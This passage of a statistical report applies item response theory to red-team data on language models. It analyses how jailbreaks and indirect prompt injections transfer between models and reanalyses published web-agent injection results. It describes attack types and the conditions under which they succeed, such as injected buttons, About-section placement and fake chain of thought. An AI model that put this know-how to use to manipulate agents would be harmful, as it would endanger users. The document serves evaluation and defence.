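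3. Hold the θ values fixed and find the best a and b for each attack.
4. Rescale everything to the chosen origin and unit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values settle.

Because a multiplies θ and both are unknown, the fitting procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Running it from several starting points is a sensible way to check for this.

Joint estimation also exaggerates the differences between models when there are few of them. Consider a Rasch model with two language models whose θ values differ by D. Attacks that beat both or neither provide no information about D. For each attack that beats exactly one, the best-fitting b lies halfway between the two θ values, so joint estimation sets σ(D/2) equal to the share of these attacks that beat the weaker model. But the true probability that such an attack beats the weaker model is σ(D), because b cancels out. If the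 share is 73%, the correct D is 1 and joint estimation gives 2, however many attacks the team collects. The exaggeration shrinks to roughly 8% with 13 models.

Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the problem by using probabilities like σ(D), which don't depend on b. This works for the Rasch model but not for the 2PL, where b doesn't cancel.

Marginal maximum likelihood treats the models as a sample from a population, usually with normally distributed θ. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) describes the standard method, which R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin published in 1981. The software uses its current estimates of the attacks' parameters to calculate how probable each value on a grid of θ values is for each model. It then refits each attack's curve, weighting each model at each grid value by that probability, and repeats the two steps until the attacks' parameters settle. It estimates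 each model's θ after that. Setting the population's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1 also fixes the scale.

### Estimates that run to infinity

Suppose four models have θ values of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an attack succeeds against the first two but not the others. With b = 0.5, halfway between the two groups, the probability of exactly this pattern depends on a.

| a | Probability of the observed pattern |
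|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 99% |

A steeper curve always fits a perfect split better, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of a is infinite. But an attack whose true a is 1 would produce this pattern about a quarter of the time. Perfect splits are common when there are few models, so the attacks that look the most discriminating may look that way only by chance.

An attack that never works has no finite b either, because lowering b always makes the failures more probable. If an attack works on every model, b goes to positive infinity instead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which all the models behaved alike, since these give no information about differences between the models. For a red team, though, an attack that works on every model is an important finding, and the report on the exercise should list it even if it is left out of the IRT fit.

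Models have the same problem. If a model resists everything, its maximum-likelihood θ is infinite.

### Priors and Bayesian fits

A prior is a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to a parameter before seeing the data. It makes extreme values less plausible, which keeps the estimates finite. Spagliardi and colleagues used a standard normal prior for b and a log-normal prior for a, so the logarithm of a follows a normal distribution. In the four-model case above, with θ and b held fixed, the log-normal prior lowers the most probable a from infinity to about 0.9. The prior largely determines this estimate because four outcomes contain so little information.

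Priors can also affect estimates at the top of the scale. Suppose a model resists every attack, and each attack has a = 1 and b = 0. With a standard normal prior, the model's most probable θ is about 1.6 after 10 attacks and 3.4 after 100. The difference comes only from the number of attacks, so a red team should be cautious about ranking unbeaten models that faced different numbers of them.

Spagliardi and colleagues present it as an advantage of IRT that θ separates models with similar safety scores. On one set of 1,000 red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units. Much of that spread comes from the logistic scale, because converting the two scores to log-odds without IRT already puts them 3.8 units apart. The difference between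 43 unsafe responses and one is real, but the exact position of the top model depends on a single failure.

A fully Bayesian fit shows this uncertainty by giving a range of plausible values for each parameter. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) used NUTS, an algorithm that draws samples from the joint distribution of all the parameters. The samples give credible intervals directly, but NUTS becomes slower and can run into numerical trouble as the number of parameters grows. Variational inference, which Spagliardi and colleagues used for their attack parameters, approximates that distribution with a simpler one. It is much faster but often makes the intervals too narrow.

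### Few models and many attacks

Red-team tables usually have more attacks than models, perhaps hundreds of attacks and a dozen models, whereas a school test may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions. Red-team estimates of θ can therefore be fairly precise while those of a and b are not.

One result provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's robustness θ, where P is the chance that the model resists the attack. The standard error of θ is about one divided by the square root of the total information. Under the Rasch model, each result provides at most 0.25, so 500 attacks with P near 0.5 can reduce the standard error to 0.09. For an attack's difficulty b, the information is summed over models instead. With 13 models, the standard error of b is at least 0.55, so its 95% interval is more than two units wide.

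Takayama and Shimizu found the same pattern in simulations. The error in the item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four fitting methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on real benchmarks. Marginal maximum likelihood and Bayesian sampling could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods, variational inference and a neural network, could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when their abilities weren't normally distributed. A red-team table is likely to have both few models and non-normal abilities, especially if it contains a cluster of similar models from one developer. But a table with 13 models and a few hundred attacks is small compared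 with most benchmarks, so the slower methods should still be practical.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic about small sets of models. It removed each of its 12 models in turn and found that the estimated difficulties changed little. This shows that no single model dominated the results, but it doesn't test whether another 12 models would give similar difficulties, because any two of the reduced sets had at least 10 models in common.

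In a stricter test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each half. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
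| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the top prompts was noise. Priors helped a lot, but part of the gain is automatic because they pull the estimates from both halves towards the same typical value. A prior strong enough to make every a equal would give 100% retention whatever the prompts were like. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameter values unchanged, so theirs were much weaker than that. Even so, each half contained dozens of models, many from the same families (36 of the full set of 192 were Qwen models). A team with 13 models could put only six or seven in each half, so its estimates of a would probably hold up less well.

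### Repeated tries and fractional responses

If a red team repeats each attack, it can fit the counts directly. A cell where the model resisted r of n tries adds r·log P + (n − r)·log(1 − P) to the log-likelihood. Takayama and Shimizu use the same expression with a fraction between 0 and 1 in place of r/n, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. The result is not strictly a log-likelihood, but it still leads to the right estimates if the fractions are correct on average, because the errors then cancel out at the true parameter values.

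Fractional results can contain much more information than single yes-or-no outcomes. Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 simulated test-takers with yes-or-no results and found that adding 50 with fractional results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with yes-or-no results. Adding noisy yes-or-no results to a precise fractional sample at first made the estimates worse, because the method weighted all observations equally. A red team can avoid some of this problem by keeping counts, so that a cell with 50 tries has more influence than a cell with one.

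The two kinds of data must also measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public leaderboards that had 22 models in common. These models tended to get higher θ values from the yes-or-no records than from the probabilities. Most of the gap seemed to come from the difference between a model's probability of answering correctly and whether its top choice was correct. A similar gap could arise between laboratories that use different sampling settings. A model that refuses a prompt on 60% of random samples might refuse every time if it always picks the most likely next word.

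Some judges give continuous scores, which Balkır and colleagues model with a normal distribution. Its mean is the usual logistic curve, μ, and its variance is kμ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise. A single yes-or-no result has k = 1, and the average of ten independent tries would have k = 0.1. Balkır and colleagues note that the beta distribution, a common choice for fractions, can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1 without adjustment. Such scores are common in red-team tables because many attacks fail every time.

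*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu et al., 2026) uses a beta distribution and reports reliable item estimates from as few as two test-takers. However, its simulation generated the data from the same IRT model it fitted, and the success probabilities had an error of only about 0.01. Matching that precision for an attack that works half the time would take around 2,500 tries of the attack on each model. With two models and exact probabilities, each attack has two data points and two parameters, so the 2PL fits perfectly even if it is wrong, and testing it requires at least a third model.

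### Attacks as the sample

Because there are few models, an analyst might treat the attacks as the sample and the models as the test items. Under the Rasch model this changes nothing important, because θ − b still has one parameter for each model and one for each attack. Marginal estimates may differ slightly, because the normal distribution now applies to b instead of θ.

For the 2PL the switch gives a different model:

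P(resist) = σ(g(θ − b)),

where the discrimination, g, belongs to the language model. With 13 models and 500 attacks there are only 26 parameters for the models, and each model's pair is estimated from 500 results. A low g describes a model with patchy defences, which falls to some attacks that most models resist and resists some that beat most models.

In the ordinary 2PL, the models have the same order of robustness under every attack, but which attack is stronger can depend on the model. The reversed version instead keeps the order of the attacks the same for every model and lets the order of the models depend on the attack. The opening example fits only the ordinary version, because the attack with a = 2 beat the weak model more often than the attack with a = 0.5 did, but beat the robust model less often. No positive values of g in the reversed version can reproduce that. The Rasch model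 requires the order of the models to be the same for every attack and the order of the attacks to be the same for every model.

Treating attacks as the sample suits a red team that wants to know how its 13 models would fare against new attacks of the same kind. To predict how its existing attacks would work on a new model, the team needs a curve for each attack and should treat the models as the sample. A Bayesian fit can treat both as samples. In practice, neither the attacks nor the models are a random sample, because red-teamers choose their attacks and developers release related models.

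### Choosing between the models

A model with more parameters will almost always fit the data it was trained on better. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) correct for this by charging for each parameter:

AIC = 2m − 2·log L and BIC = m·log n − 2·log L.

Here m is the number of parameters, L is the likelihood of the data at the fitted values, and n is the number of test-takers. Lower values are better.

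Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the Rasch model and the 2PL on eight benchmarks. The 2PL had the lower (better) AIC on all eight, but the Rasch model had the lower BIC on seven. On HarmBench, the 2PL's AIC was 615 points lower than the Rasch model's, but its BIC was 304 points higher. The 2PL adds almost 300 discrimination parameters there, and with about 170 models in the sample, BIC's penalty is 5.1 points per parameter, compared with 2 for AIC.

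They chose the 2PL because a separate statistical test rejected equal discriminations on every benchmark and because the fitted discriminations (a) varied roughly tenfold. The tenfold range is weaker evidence than it looks, because the highest discriminations shrank a lot in their split-half check when they fitted the model without priors. But with priors, enough of the difference remained to suggest that some of the variation is real.

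BIC would do little to protect a small red team from overfitting. With 13 models, its penalty is only 2.6 points per parameter, hardly more than AIC's, although overfitting is a much greater danger with so few models.

Held-out prediction is a more direct test. The analyst hides some cells, fits each candidate model to the rest, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the hidden outcomes. A candidate model that gives an outcome a probability of 88% scores −0.13 if it happens and −2.12 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes lower the total sharply. Hiding individual cells tests predictions for known attacks on known models, while hiding whole models tests whether the attacks' parameters carry over to new ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid whole models when they compared fits with different numbers of traits. The analyst should hide different settings of the same model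 together, because otherwise the data used for fitting will include a near-copy of what is being predicted.

Checks on the original data are much weaker. Spagliardi and colleagues found that their fitted 2PL reproduced each prompt's average safety score with a typical error of at most 0.04. They note that this isn't an out-of-sample test, and a model with a separate b for every prompt should match those averages closely anyway.

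For a table of a dozen models, Rasch is a reasonable starting point. The 2PL, with a prior that pulls every *a* towards a common value, is worth adopting if it predicts hidden cells better than Rasch does.

### Equal pass rates and unequal robustness

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object that IRT assumes a theory of ability, which users often leave unstated. Two models with the same accuracy can get different θ values if their errors fall on items with different discriminations, so it is a mistake to read θ as a better-measured pass rate.

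The effect can be large. For example, in a set of ten attacks with b = 0, five have a = 2 and five have a = 0.5. Model X resists only the attacks with a = 2, and model Y resists only those with a = 0.5. Both resist half the attacks, but the maximum-likelihood θ is about 0.86 for X and −0.86 for Y.

Takayama and Shimizu show that the difference arises because, at the best-fitting θ, the predicted average must match the observed average when each item is weighted by its a. So θ depends on a weighted pass rate, which is 80% for X and 20% for Y. The Rasch model weights all items equally, so two models that faced the same attacks and resisted the same number always get the same θ. An analyst who wants equal pass rates to mean equal robustness can therefore choose Rasch.

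Jo and Wilson don't consider the plain average neutral either, because it assumes that all items are equally informative. They recommend stating what a higher score is supposed to mean and repeating the analysis under other plausible theories. In their experiment with seven open models, accuracy and IRT generally gave consistent rankings. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between θ and the raw safety score on all six benchmarks. The choice of scoring method matters most when comparing models whose scores are close or that fail in different ways.

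Whether the weights are fair depends on why some attacks have a low a. If their results are mostly noise, counting them less gives a better estimate of robustness. But these attacks may exploit a separate weakness that few others in the table test. If 90 attacks are role-play jailbreaks and ten are instructions hidden in web pages, a one-dimensional fit may give the ten a low a and largely ignore them, although an attacker could still use them. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, the plain averages of models derived from Mistral differed from those of other models with similar θ values, but the weighted averages were nearly the same. They warn that the weighting produces this agreement by construction, so it isn't evidence that the differences between model families have disappeared.

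## What a single scale predicts about transfer

A single scale of robustness would produce the transfer asymmetry, but so would many other structures. When a red team tries the same pool of attacks on two models, the models' attack success rates (ASRs) determine the ratio between the two transfer rates, regardless of how many dimensions robustness has.

### The ratio of the two transfer rates

Let J be the share of the pool that beats both model A and model B. By definition,

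T(A→B) = J / ASR(A) and T(B→A) = J / ASR(B).

Dividing the first by the second cancels J:

T(A→B) / T(B→A) = ASR(B) / ASR(A).

If B falls to twice as many attacks as A, the transfer rate from A to B is exactly twice the rate from B to A. This follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, with no assumptions about θ, b or the number of traits. At least one attack must beat both models, since otherwise both transfer rates are zero. The rates must also come from the same attacks and verdicts, so the ratio can differ if some attacks ran on only one model.

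Suppose attacks of difficulty −2, 0 and 2 are equally common in a pool, model A has θ = 2, model B has θ = 0, and the Rasch model holds. Under local independence, the chance that an attack beats both models is the product of its chances of beating each one.

| Attack difficulty (b) | Beats A | Beats B | Beats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 12% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 44% |
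| Whole pool | 21% | 50% | 17% |

The transfer rate from A to B is 16.7/21.2, or 79%, and the rate from B to A is 16.7/50, or 33%. Their ratio is 2.35, the same as the ratio of the ASRs.

If the models kept these ASRs but failed independently, beating A would not change an attack's chance of beating B. The transfer rate from A to B would then be B's ASR, 50%, and the rate from B to A would be A's, 21%. The ratio of the two rates would still be 2.35, and it would stay the same if the models' weaknesses overlapped less than expected by chance.

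| How the successes overlap | Beats both | A to B | B to A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than by chance | 5% | 24% | 10% | 2.35 |
| By chance (independent) | 10.6% | 50% | 21% | 2.35 |
| Single scale (Rasch) | 16.7% | 79% | 33% | 2.35 |
| As much as possible | 21.2% | 100% | 42% | 2.35 |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, points out that prompts developed against a strongly aligned model may fail against it and still get past a weaker one. This is also weak evidence for a single scale. In the Rasch example, 42% of the attacks that fail against A beat B, but the figure would be 50% if the models failed independently.

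### Overlap beyond chance

Transfer rates are evidence for a shared scale to the extent that they exceed their targets' ASRs, which are the rates expected by chance. In the example, 79% is 1.58 times B's ASR and 33% is 1.58 times A's. These factors are always equal because both are J / (ASR(A) × ASR(B)). Once the two ASRs are known, the transfer rate in one direction therefore determines the rate in the other, and reporting both adds no further evidence.

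*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) splits the rate at which two models fail together into a part expected under independence and a part due to correlation. For attacks,

J = ASR(A) × ASR(B) + C,

where C is the covariance between the two models' results. The 16.7% in the example is 10.6% from independence plus 6.1% from covariance. On a single scale, the covariance comes entirely from differences between attacks. The strong attacks are more likely to beat both models, and the weak ones are more likely to fail against both. If every attack had b = 0, C would be zero and transfer would be no better than chance, even though one trait still explained everything. A red team that tries 500 attacks of similar strength could therefore find little excess transfer and wrongly conclude that its models have unrelated weaknesses.

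How often two models give the same result is a poor measure of how much their weaknesses overlap. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items. Two models that each resist 95% of attacks would agree just as often even if their weaknesses were unrelated.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared the errors of people and image classifiers, corrects for this with a statistic called error consistency (κ, or kappa). κ is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by what that difference would be if agreement were perfect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the idea to the probabilities that language models assign to their answers. But κ can reach 1 only if the two models agree on every attack, which is impossible when their ASRs differ. For the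 models in the example, κ is 0.24, and it would be only 0.42 if every attack that succeeded against A also succeeded against B.

A better measure for this purpose compares the overlap with the most that the two ASRs allow. Van Schuur (2003), in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, describes one that the psychologist Jane Loevinger introduced in 1948, the coefficient of homogeneity, H. It counts the cases that contradict the expected order, which here are the attacks that beat the more robust model and fail against the weaker one. H is 1 minus the observed number of such cases divided by the number expected under independence. In the example, 4.5% of the pool contradicts the order, compared with 10.6% under independence, so H is 0.58. When A is the more robust model, H also follows directly from a transfer rate:

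H = (T(A→B) − ASR(B)) / (1 − ASR(B)).

An H of 0 means transfer is no better than chance, and an H of 1 means every attack that beats A also beats B. For positive correlations, H is equivalent to the normalised correlation in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*.

Even a large excess doesn't prove there is only one dimension. Suppose a pool has 100 role-play jailbreaks and 100 attacks that hide instructions in web pages.

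| Type of attack | Beat A | Beat B | Beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (100) | 5 | 75 | 5 |
| Hidden instructions (100) | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| All (200) | 40 | 100 | 30 |

The transfer rates are 75% from A to B and 30% from B to A, close to those in the Rasch example, and H is 0.5. But A is better than B at resisting role-play and worse at resisting hidden instructions. A single θ for each model could not reproduce this pattern, and an analyst who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect it existed.

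### One order of models and nested successes

A single scale also implies a stronger prediction, which the results in the last table contradict. If model A is more robust than model B, every attack should be at least as likely to succeed against B as against A. This holds for the Rasch model, and for the two-parameter model (2PL) if no attack has negative discrimination. Apart from sampling error, the models should therefore rank in the same order on role-play attacks, hidden instructions, and any other subset of attacks that the analyst picks without looking at the results for the models being compared.

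Guttman's deterministic rule is the extreme case. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* quotes his 1944 description of a chart with people as rows and test items as columns, in which the analysis "would establish an order among the rows and the columns". Under this rule, sorting red-team data by model robustness and attack difficulty arranges the successes in a staircase. Any attack that succeeds against one model also succeeds against every weaker one, so the transfer rate from a stronger model to a weaker one is always 100%.

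Van Schuur notes that the Rasch model becomes Guttman's as the items' shared discrimination goes to infinity. In the three-attack example, T(A→B) is 60% if every attack has a = 0.5, 79% if a = 1 and 96% if a = 2. How closely the successes nest therefore depends on both the number of dimensions and how sharply attacks separate models. When outcomes are this noisy, a few attacks that beat A but fail against B are no reason to reject a single scale. An attack that beats A on nine tries out of ten but B on only one would be much harder to explain with a single scale.

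Adding a third model, C, makes the predictions easier to see. Below, C has θ = 1, midway between A and B, and all three models face the same pool of attacks. The diagonal gives the chance that an attack that has beaten a model once will beat it on a second try.

| Source | Target A (θ = 2) | Target C (θ = 1) | Target B (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 63% | 79% |
| C | 38% | 58% | 75% |
| B | 33% | 52% | 69% |
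| ASR on the whole pool | 21% | 35% | 50% |

The figures in every row rise from left to right, because the targets keep the same order whichever model the attacks come from. The figures in each column also rise steadily with the robustness of the source. If the models failed independently, every figure in a column would equal the target's ASR. The rise in the columns is therefore evidence of a shared scale, unlike the asymmetry between two models. The rise can be small. For example, attacks that beat A transfer to B only four percentage points more often than attacks that beat C do.

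The diagonal also helps explain why many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on their source models. Because some first successes are lucky, an attack that has beaten A once has only a 42% chance of beating A again, though it has a 79% chance of beating B.

The prediction about rows is more secure than the one about columns. The order within a row requires only that every attack be at least as likely to beat a weaker target as a stronger one. The rise within a column can fail, even on a single scale, if attacks differ in discrimination. For example, a pool might contain two attacks, both with b = 1, one with a = 0.5 and the other with a = 2. Attacks that beat a source with θ = 0 transfer to another model with θ = 0 in 77% of cases. If the source has θ = 2, the rate falls to 68%. The attack with a = 2 is more likely to beat weak models but rarely beats the robust source,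 so most successes against that source come from the attack with a = 0.5. A column that falls as the source becomes more robust therefore contradicts the Rasch model but not necessarily every one-dimensional model.

### Attacks developed separately on each source

The ratio identity applies to the web-agent study by Korgul and colleagues because they tried the same attacks on every model. But in many other transfer studies, attackers work on one model until some attacks succeed, then someone reruns the successful ones on other models.

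Keeping only successes selects for strong attacks, and a more robust source selects more heavily. In the three-attack example, the pool's average difficulty is 0, but the attacks that succeed on A average 1.51 and those that succeed on B average 1.02. Attacks with b = 2 make up about 78% of the successes on A and 59% of those on B. This selection would raise transfer from robust models even if the attacks had nothing in common except strength, though the shared basic weakness that Dziemian and colleagues proposed may still be real.

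If attackers drew from the same mix of attacks for both models, the ratio identity would still hold approximately, even if no attack appeared in both samples. It breaks down when the mixes differ. Let pool 1 contain everything that attackers tried on A, and pool 2 everything they tried on B. Then

T(A→B) / T(B→A) = (J₁ / J₂) × (ASR₂ / ASR₁),

where J₁ and J₂ are the shares of each pool that would beat both models, ASR₁ is A's success rate on pool 1, and ASR₂ is B's on pool 2. With a common pool, J₁ and J₂ are equal and cancel.

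People tend to use stronger attacks against more robust models. Suppose model A is tested with pool 1, an even mix of attacks with b = 0 and b = 2, and the less robust model B with pool 2, an even mix of b = −2 and b = 0. The ASR is 31% on both models, because the stronger attacks exactly offset A's greater robustness. Applying the identity to those ASRs would suggest equal transfer in both directions, but the actual rates are 81% from A to B and 10% from B to A.

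The asymmetry can disappear with other mixes of attacks. If attackers used only attacks with b = 0 on A and only attacks with b = 2 on B, transfer would be 50% in both directions, although A is two units more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as specific to an attack protocol. With separate pools, a transfer rate also depends on the protocol used to find the attacks, so the asymmetry reflects the attackers' choices as well as the models' robustness.

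The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues falls between a shared pool of attacks and a separate pool for each model. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't choose a target by its reputation, but they could switch models freely and adapt an attack that had worked on another model. Dziemian and colleagues warn that adapting attacks this way may have inflated transfer. For the reruns, they sampled at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so the sample can't show how much more often attacks succeeded against one model than another.

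Comparing targets within a row avoids much of this difficulty. All the targets face the same attacks, so a single scale still predicts the same order of targets in every row. The attackers must not have used results from any of those targets to choose the attacks. If the comparison includes the source, the attacks need to be rerun on it, because only attacks that succeeded there were kept and its original success rate is therefore 100%.

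### Attacks tailored to their source

So far each attack has had the same difficulty, b, for every model. Tailoring an attack to model A can break that assumption, because an attacker who optimises a string of characters against A, or rewords a prompt until A complies, may exploit a quirk of A that other models don't share.

We can represent this by adding an advantage, t, that applies only against the source model. The attack then succeeds against its source with probability σ(b + t − θ) and against any other model with the usual σ(b − θ). With the original three-attack pool for both sources, we get the following results.

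| Advantage on the source (t) | Average b of successes on A | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.51 | 79% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 69% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 58% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50% | 21% |

As t grows, success against the source becomes less informative about an attack's general strength. With unlimited tailoring, every attack succeeds against its source, so success no longer selects for stronger attacks and the transfer rate falls to the target's ordinary ASR.

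Attackers may need to tailor heavily against the most robust model but not against the others, which can reverse the expected pattern. If t is 4 on A and 0 on C, attacks from A transfer to B 58% of the time and those from C 75% of the time, even though A is more robust than C. The three models still differ on only one dimension, and the extra dependence comes from how the attackers worked, but an analyst who saw only these rates might conclude that robustness has several dimensions.

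Tailoring can also make an attack worse on other models, for example if it copies one model's formatting. In the example, suppose that an attack beats A only because it was tailored to A, and that the tailoring lowers its difficulty by two units on every other model. It would then beat B only 21% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary attack from the pool. Dziemian and colleagues report a possible mild case. Fake chain of thought, which plants invented reasoning steps for the model to continue, had the highest success rate of any strategy in the competition, at 4.3%. In the reruns it succeeded 27% of the time, slightly behind the top three strategies at around 30%. They suggest that reasoning formats may differ between models. This result is weak evidence, because the gap is small and most of the rerun attacks came from less robust models.

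Some models may also share a quirk that the rest lack, and an attack tailored to one of these models will then carry over to the others. Angell and colleagues tested this by changing how similar two models were. They trained a source model on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and none of its answers to harmful ones. For one pair, a Qwen source and a Gemma target, a measure of how similarly the two represent text rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong against the source then transferred better to the target, both for a fixed set of jailbreaks and for suffixes optimised against the retrained source.

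On a single scale with no tailoring, the similarity of two models should not affect transfer once their θ values are known. The retraining could still have improved transfer by making the source more robust, since the attacks that succeeded against it would then be stronger. This is plausible because Angell and colleagues also included 5,120 examples of the source model refusing harmful requests in the training data, to preserve its safeguards. Comparing transfer to the target with transfer to unrelated models would help separate the explanations. Greater robustness in the source should improve transfer to all of them, whereas greater similarity should mainly improve transfer to the target it was trained to imitate.

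## Checking published transfer results against the single scale

TRAP, a benchmark of 630 web-agent injections that Korgul and colleagues ran on six models, is the cleanest public test of the single scale. Every model faced the same attacks, so the evidence comes from how much the successful attacks overlap between models, not from the asymmetry.

### Recovering counts from TRAP

Korgul and colleagues give transfer rates as percentages, but the underlying counts are easy to recover. In total, 80 attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 128 against Claude Sonnet 3.7. The transfer rate from GPT-5 to Claude is 90%, and 90% of 80 is 72 attacks. The rate from Claude to GPT-5 is 56.2%, and 56.2% of 128 is the same 72 attacks.

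Doing this for every pair of models gives the number of attacks that beat both. The table lists the models from most to least robust.

| | Successes | and Llama | and Claude | and GPT-OSS | and Gemini | and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 59 | 72 | 65 | 63 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | | 81 | 71 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | | | 89 | 92 | 107 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | | | | 115 | 130 |
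| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | | | | | 146 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | | | | | |

All 15 overlaps come out the same in both directions, and the totals add up to the 948 successes that Korgul and colleagues report.

DeepSeek-R1's average transfer rate is 39.1%, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 fell to so many attacks that most of them had to fail on other models, so its rate could reach only 49.5% even with perfect nesting. The observed rate is closer to that maximum than to the 21.4% expected if the models failed independently. For GPT-5, the rate would be 100% with perfect nesting and 27.6% if the models failed independently.

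### Loevinger's H for the whole table

Loevinger's H makes all the model pairs comparable. It counts an error when an attack beats the more robust model in a pair but fails on the less robust one.

Of the 80 attacks that succeeded on GPT-5, 8 failed on Claude, and these 8 count as errors. Since 502 of all 630 attacks failed on Claude, we would expect 80 × 502/630, or about 63.7, errors if success on the two models were independent. H for this pair is therefore 1 − 8/63.7, or about 0.87.

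For the whole table, we add up the errors over all 15 pairs before dividing. There are 418 errors, against 1,159 expected, so H = 0.64. Korgul and colleagues report neither the counts nor H, so we calculated these figures from their percentages. By convention, a scale is weak if H is between 0.3 and 0.4, medium from 0.4 to 0.5 and strong above that. The pair with the lowest H, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still has a value of 0.53.

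On a single scale, the targets should also keep the same order whichever model the attacks come from. They do for attacks that beat Claude, GPT-OSS, Gemini or DeepSeek-R1, but not for attacks that beat GPT-5. Of those, 72 also beat Claude, compared with 71 for DeepSeek-R1, 65 for GPT-OSS and 63 for Gemini, although Claude is more robust than those three overall. Claude is out of place in the same way among the attacks that beat Llama. It may share some weaknesses with GPT-5 and Llama that the other models lack. But the largest gap is only ten attacks, and 59 attacks beat both GPT-5 and Llama, so chance could also explain the pattern.

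The Rasch model also predicts that attacks from more robust sources transfer better to any given target, and the results largely agree. Of the attacks that beat GPT-5, 79% also beat Gemini, compared with 72% of those that beat Llama or Claude, 67% of those that beat GPT-OSS and 53% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1. The other targets show nearly the same pattern. The only clear exceptions involve Llama. Attacks that beat Llama transferred to GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 less well than attacks that beat Claude did, although Llama had the lower ASR.

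### Tasks, buttons and failed agents

Korgul and colleagues built the 630 attacks by combining 18 everyday tasks, such as checking a calendar, with 35 persuasive texts, so the attacks are far from independent tests. Each task had a fixed place for the injected text and used either a button or a link throughout. A task that is easy to attack could therefore produce dozens of successes against every model, and H would be high even if the models' responses to the persuasive texts had little in common.

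Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successes, including 77 of GPT-5's 80. In a separate experiment, Korgul and colleagues tested 35 texts on the same email task, each in a button version and a link version. The button versions succeeded 46% of the time on both Claude and GPT-OSS, compared with 6% for the link versions. On Gemini, the rates were 66% and 9%.

We can calculate the expected errors separately for buttons and links to see how much of the nesting comes from buttons. If half the attacks used buttons and half used links, the expected total falls from 1,159 to about 981 and H falls to 0.57, so most of the nesting remains. But we can't make the same correction from the published figures for the 18 tasks, which could matter more.

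Attacks that fail on every model also raise H. They add no errors, but they make the overlap among the other attacks look less likely to be chance. On DeepSeek-R1, 273 attacks worked, and 46 others worked on Gemini, so at least 319 attacks worked on at least one model and up to 311 may have worked on none. Leaving out all 311 would reduce H to 0.30.

The failed attacks belong in the table if the agents read the injected text and ignored it, because those attacks were weak. They don't belong if the agents never reached the text, because then their failures don't measure robustness. Placement affected the success rate. On a copy of LinkedIn, attacks in a random post succeeded at most 4% of the time, while attacks in a profile's About section succeeded more than half the time.

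Llama's position is the most doubtful, because it completed only 22% of the tasks without an attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. In the placement experiment, when the user told the agent to check the About section, attacks there succeeded against Llama as often as against DeepSeek-R1. Attacks in the other three places never succeeded against Llama, but sometimes did against DeepSeek-R1. Llama's low ASR may therefore be partly because it couldn't find its way around the site. That would also explain why its attacks transferred less well than its ASR suggests, since an attack doesn't need to be strong to succeed against an incompetent agent. Removing Llama leaves H at 0.64, so the nesting doesn't depend on it.

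Korgul and colleagues ran each attack only once on each model. When they repeated a sample of 120, the overall ASR changed by less than three percentage points, but individual outcomes can still flip. In one case, Gemini clicked the planted link on one run and dismissed it as a distraction on another. Such flips would tend to make H too low by creating errors in the order.

The paper also contains hints of weaknesses specific to one model. Claude accepted a notice written in official language but flagged a friendly version as suspicious. When Korgul and colleagues adapted 35 texts to a food-delivery task, 11 succeeded against Gemini, 8 against Llama and 7 against DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 was the least robust model overall. A few examples and a difference of four attacks are not enough to reject a single scale, but they suggest where to look for another dimension.

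### Attacks from a public competition

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, has more models and more varied attacks. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 original models and two others, skipping a pairing only when the attack needed image support and the model lacked it. The reruns are therefore close to a crossed design, although every attack had already succeeded at least once.

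| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
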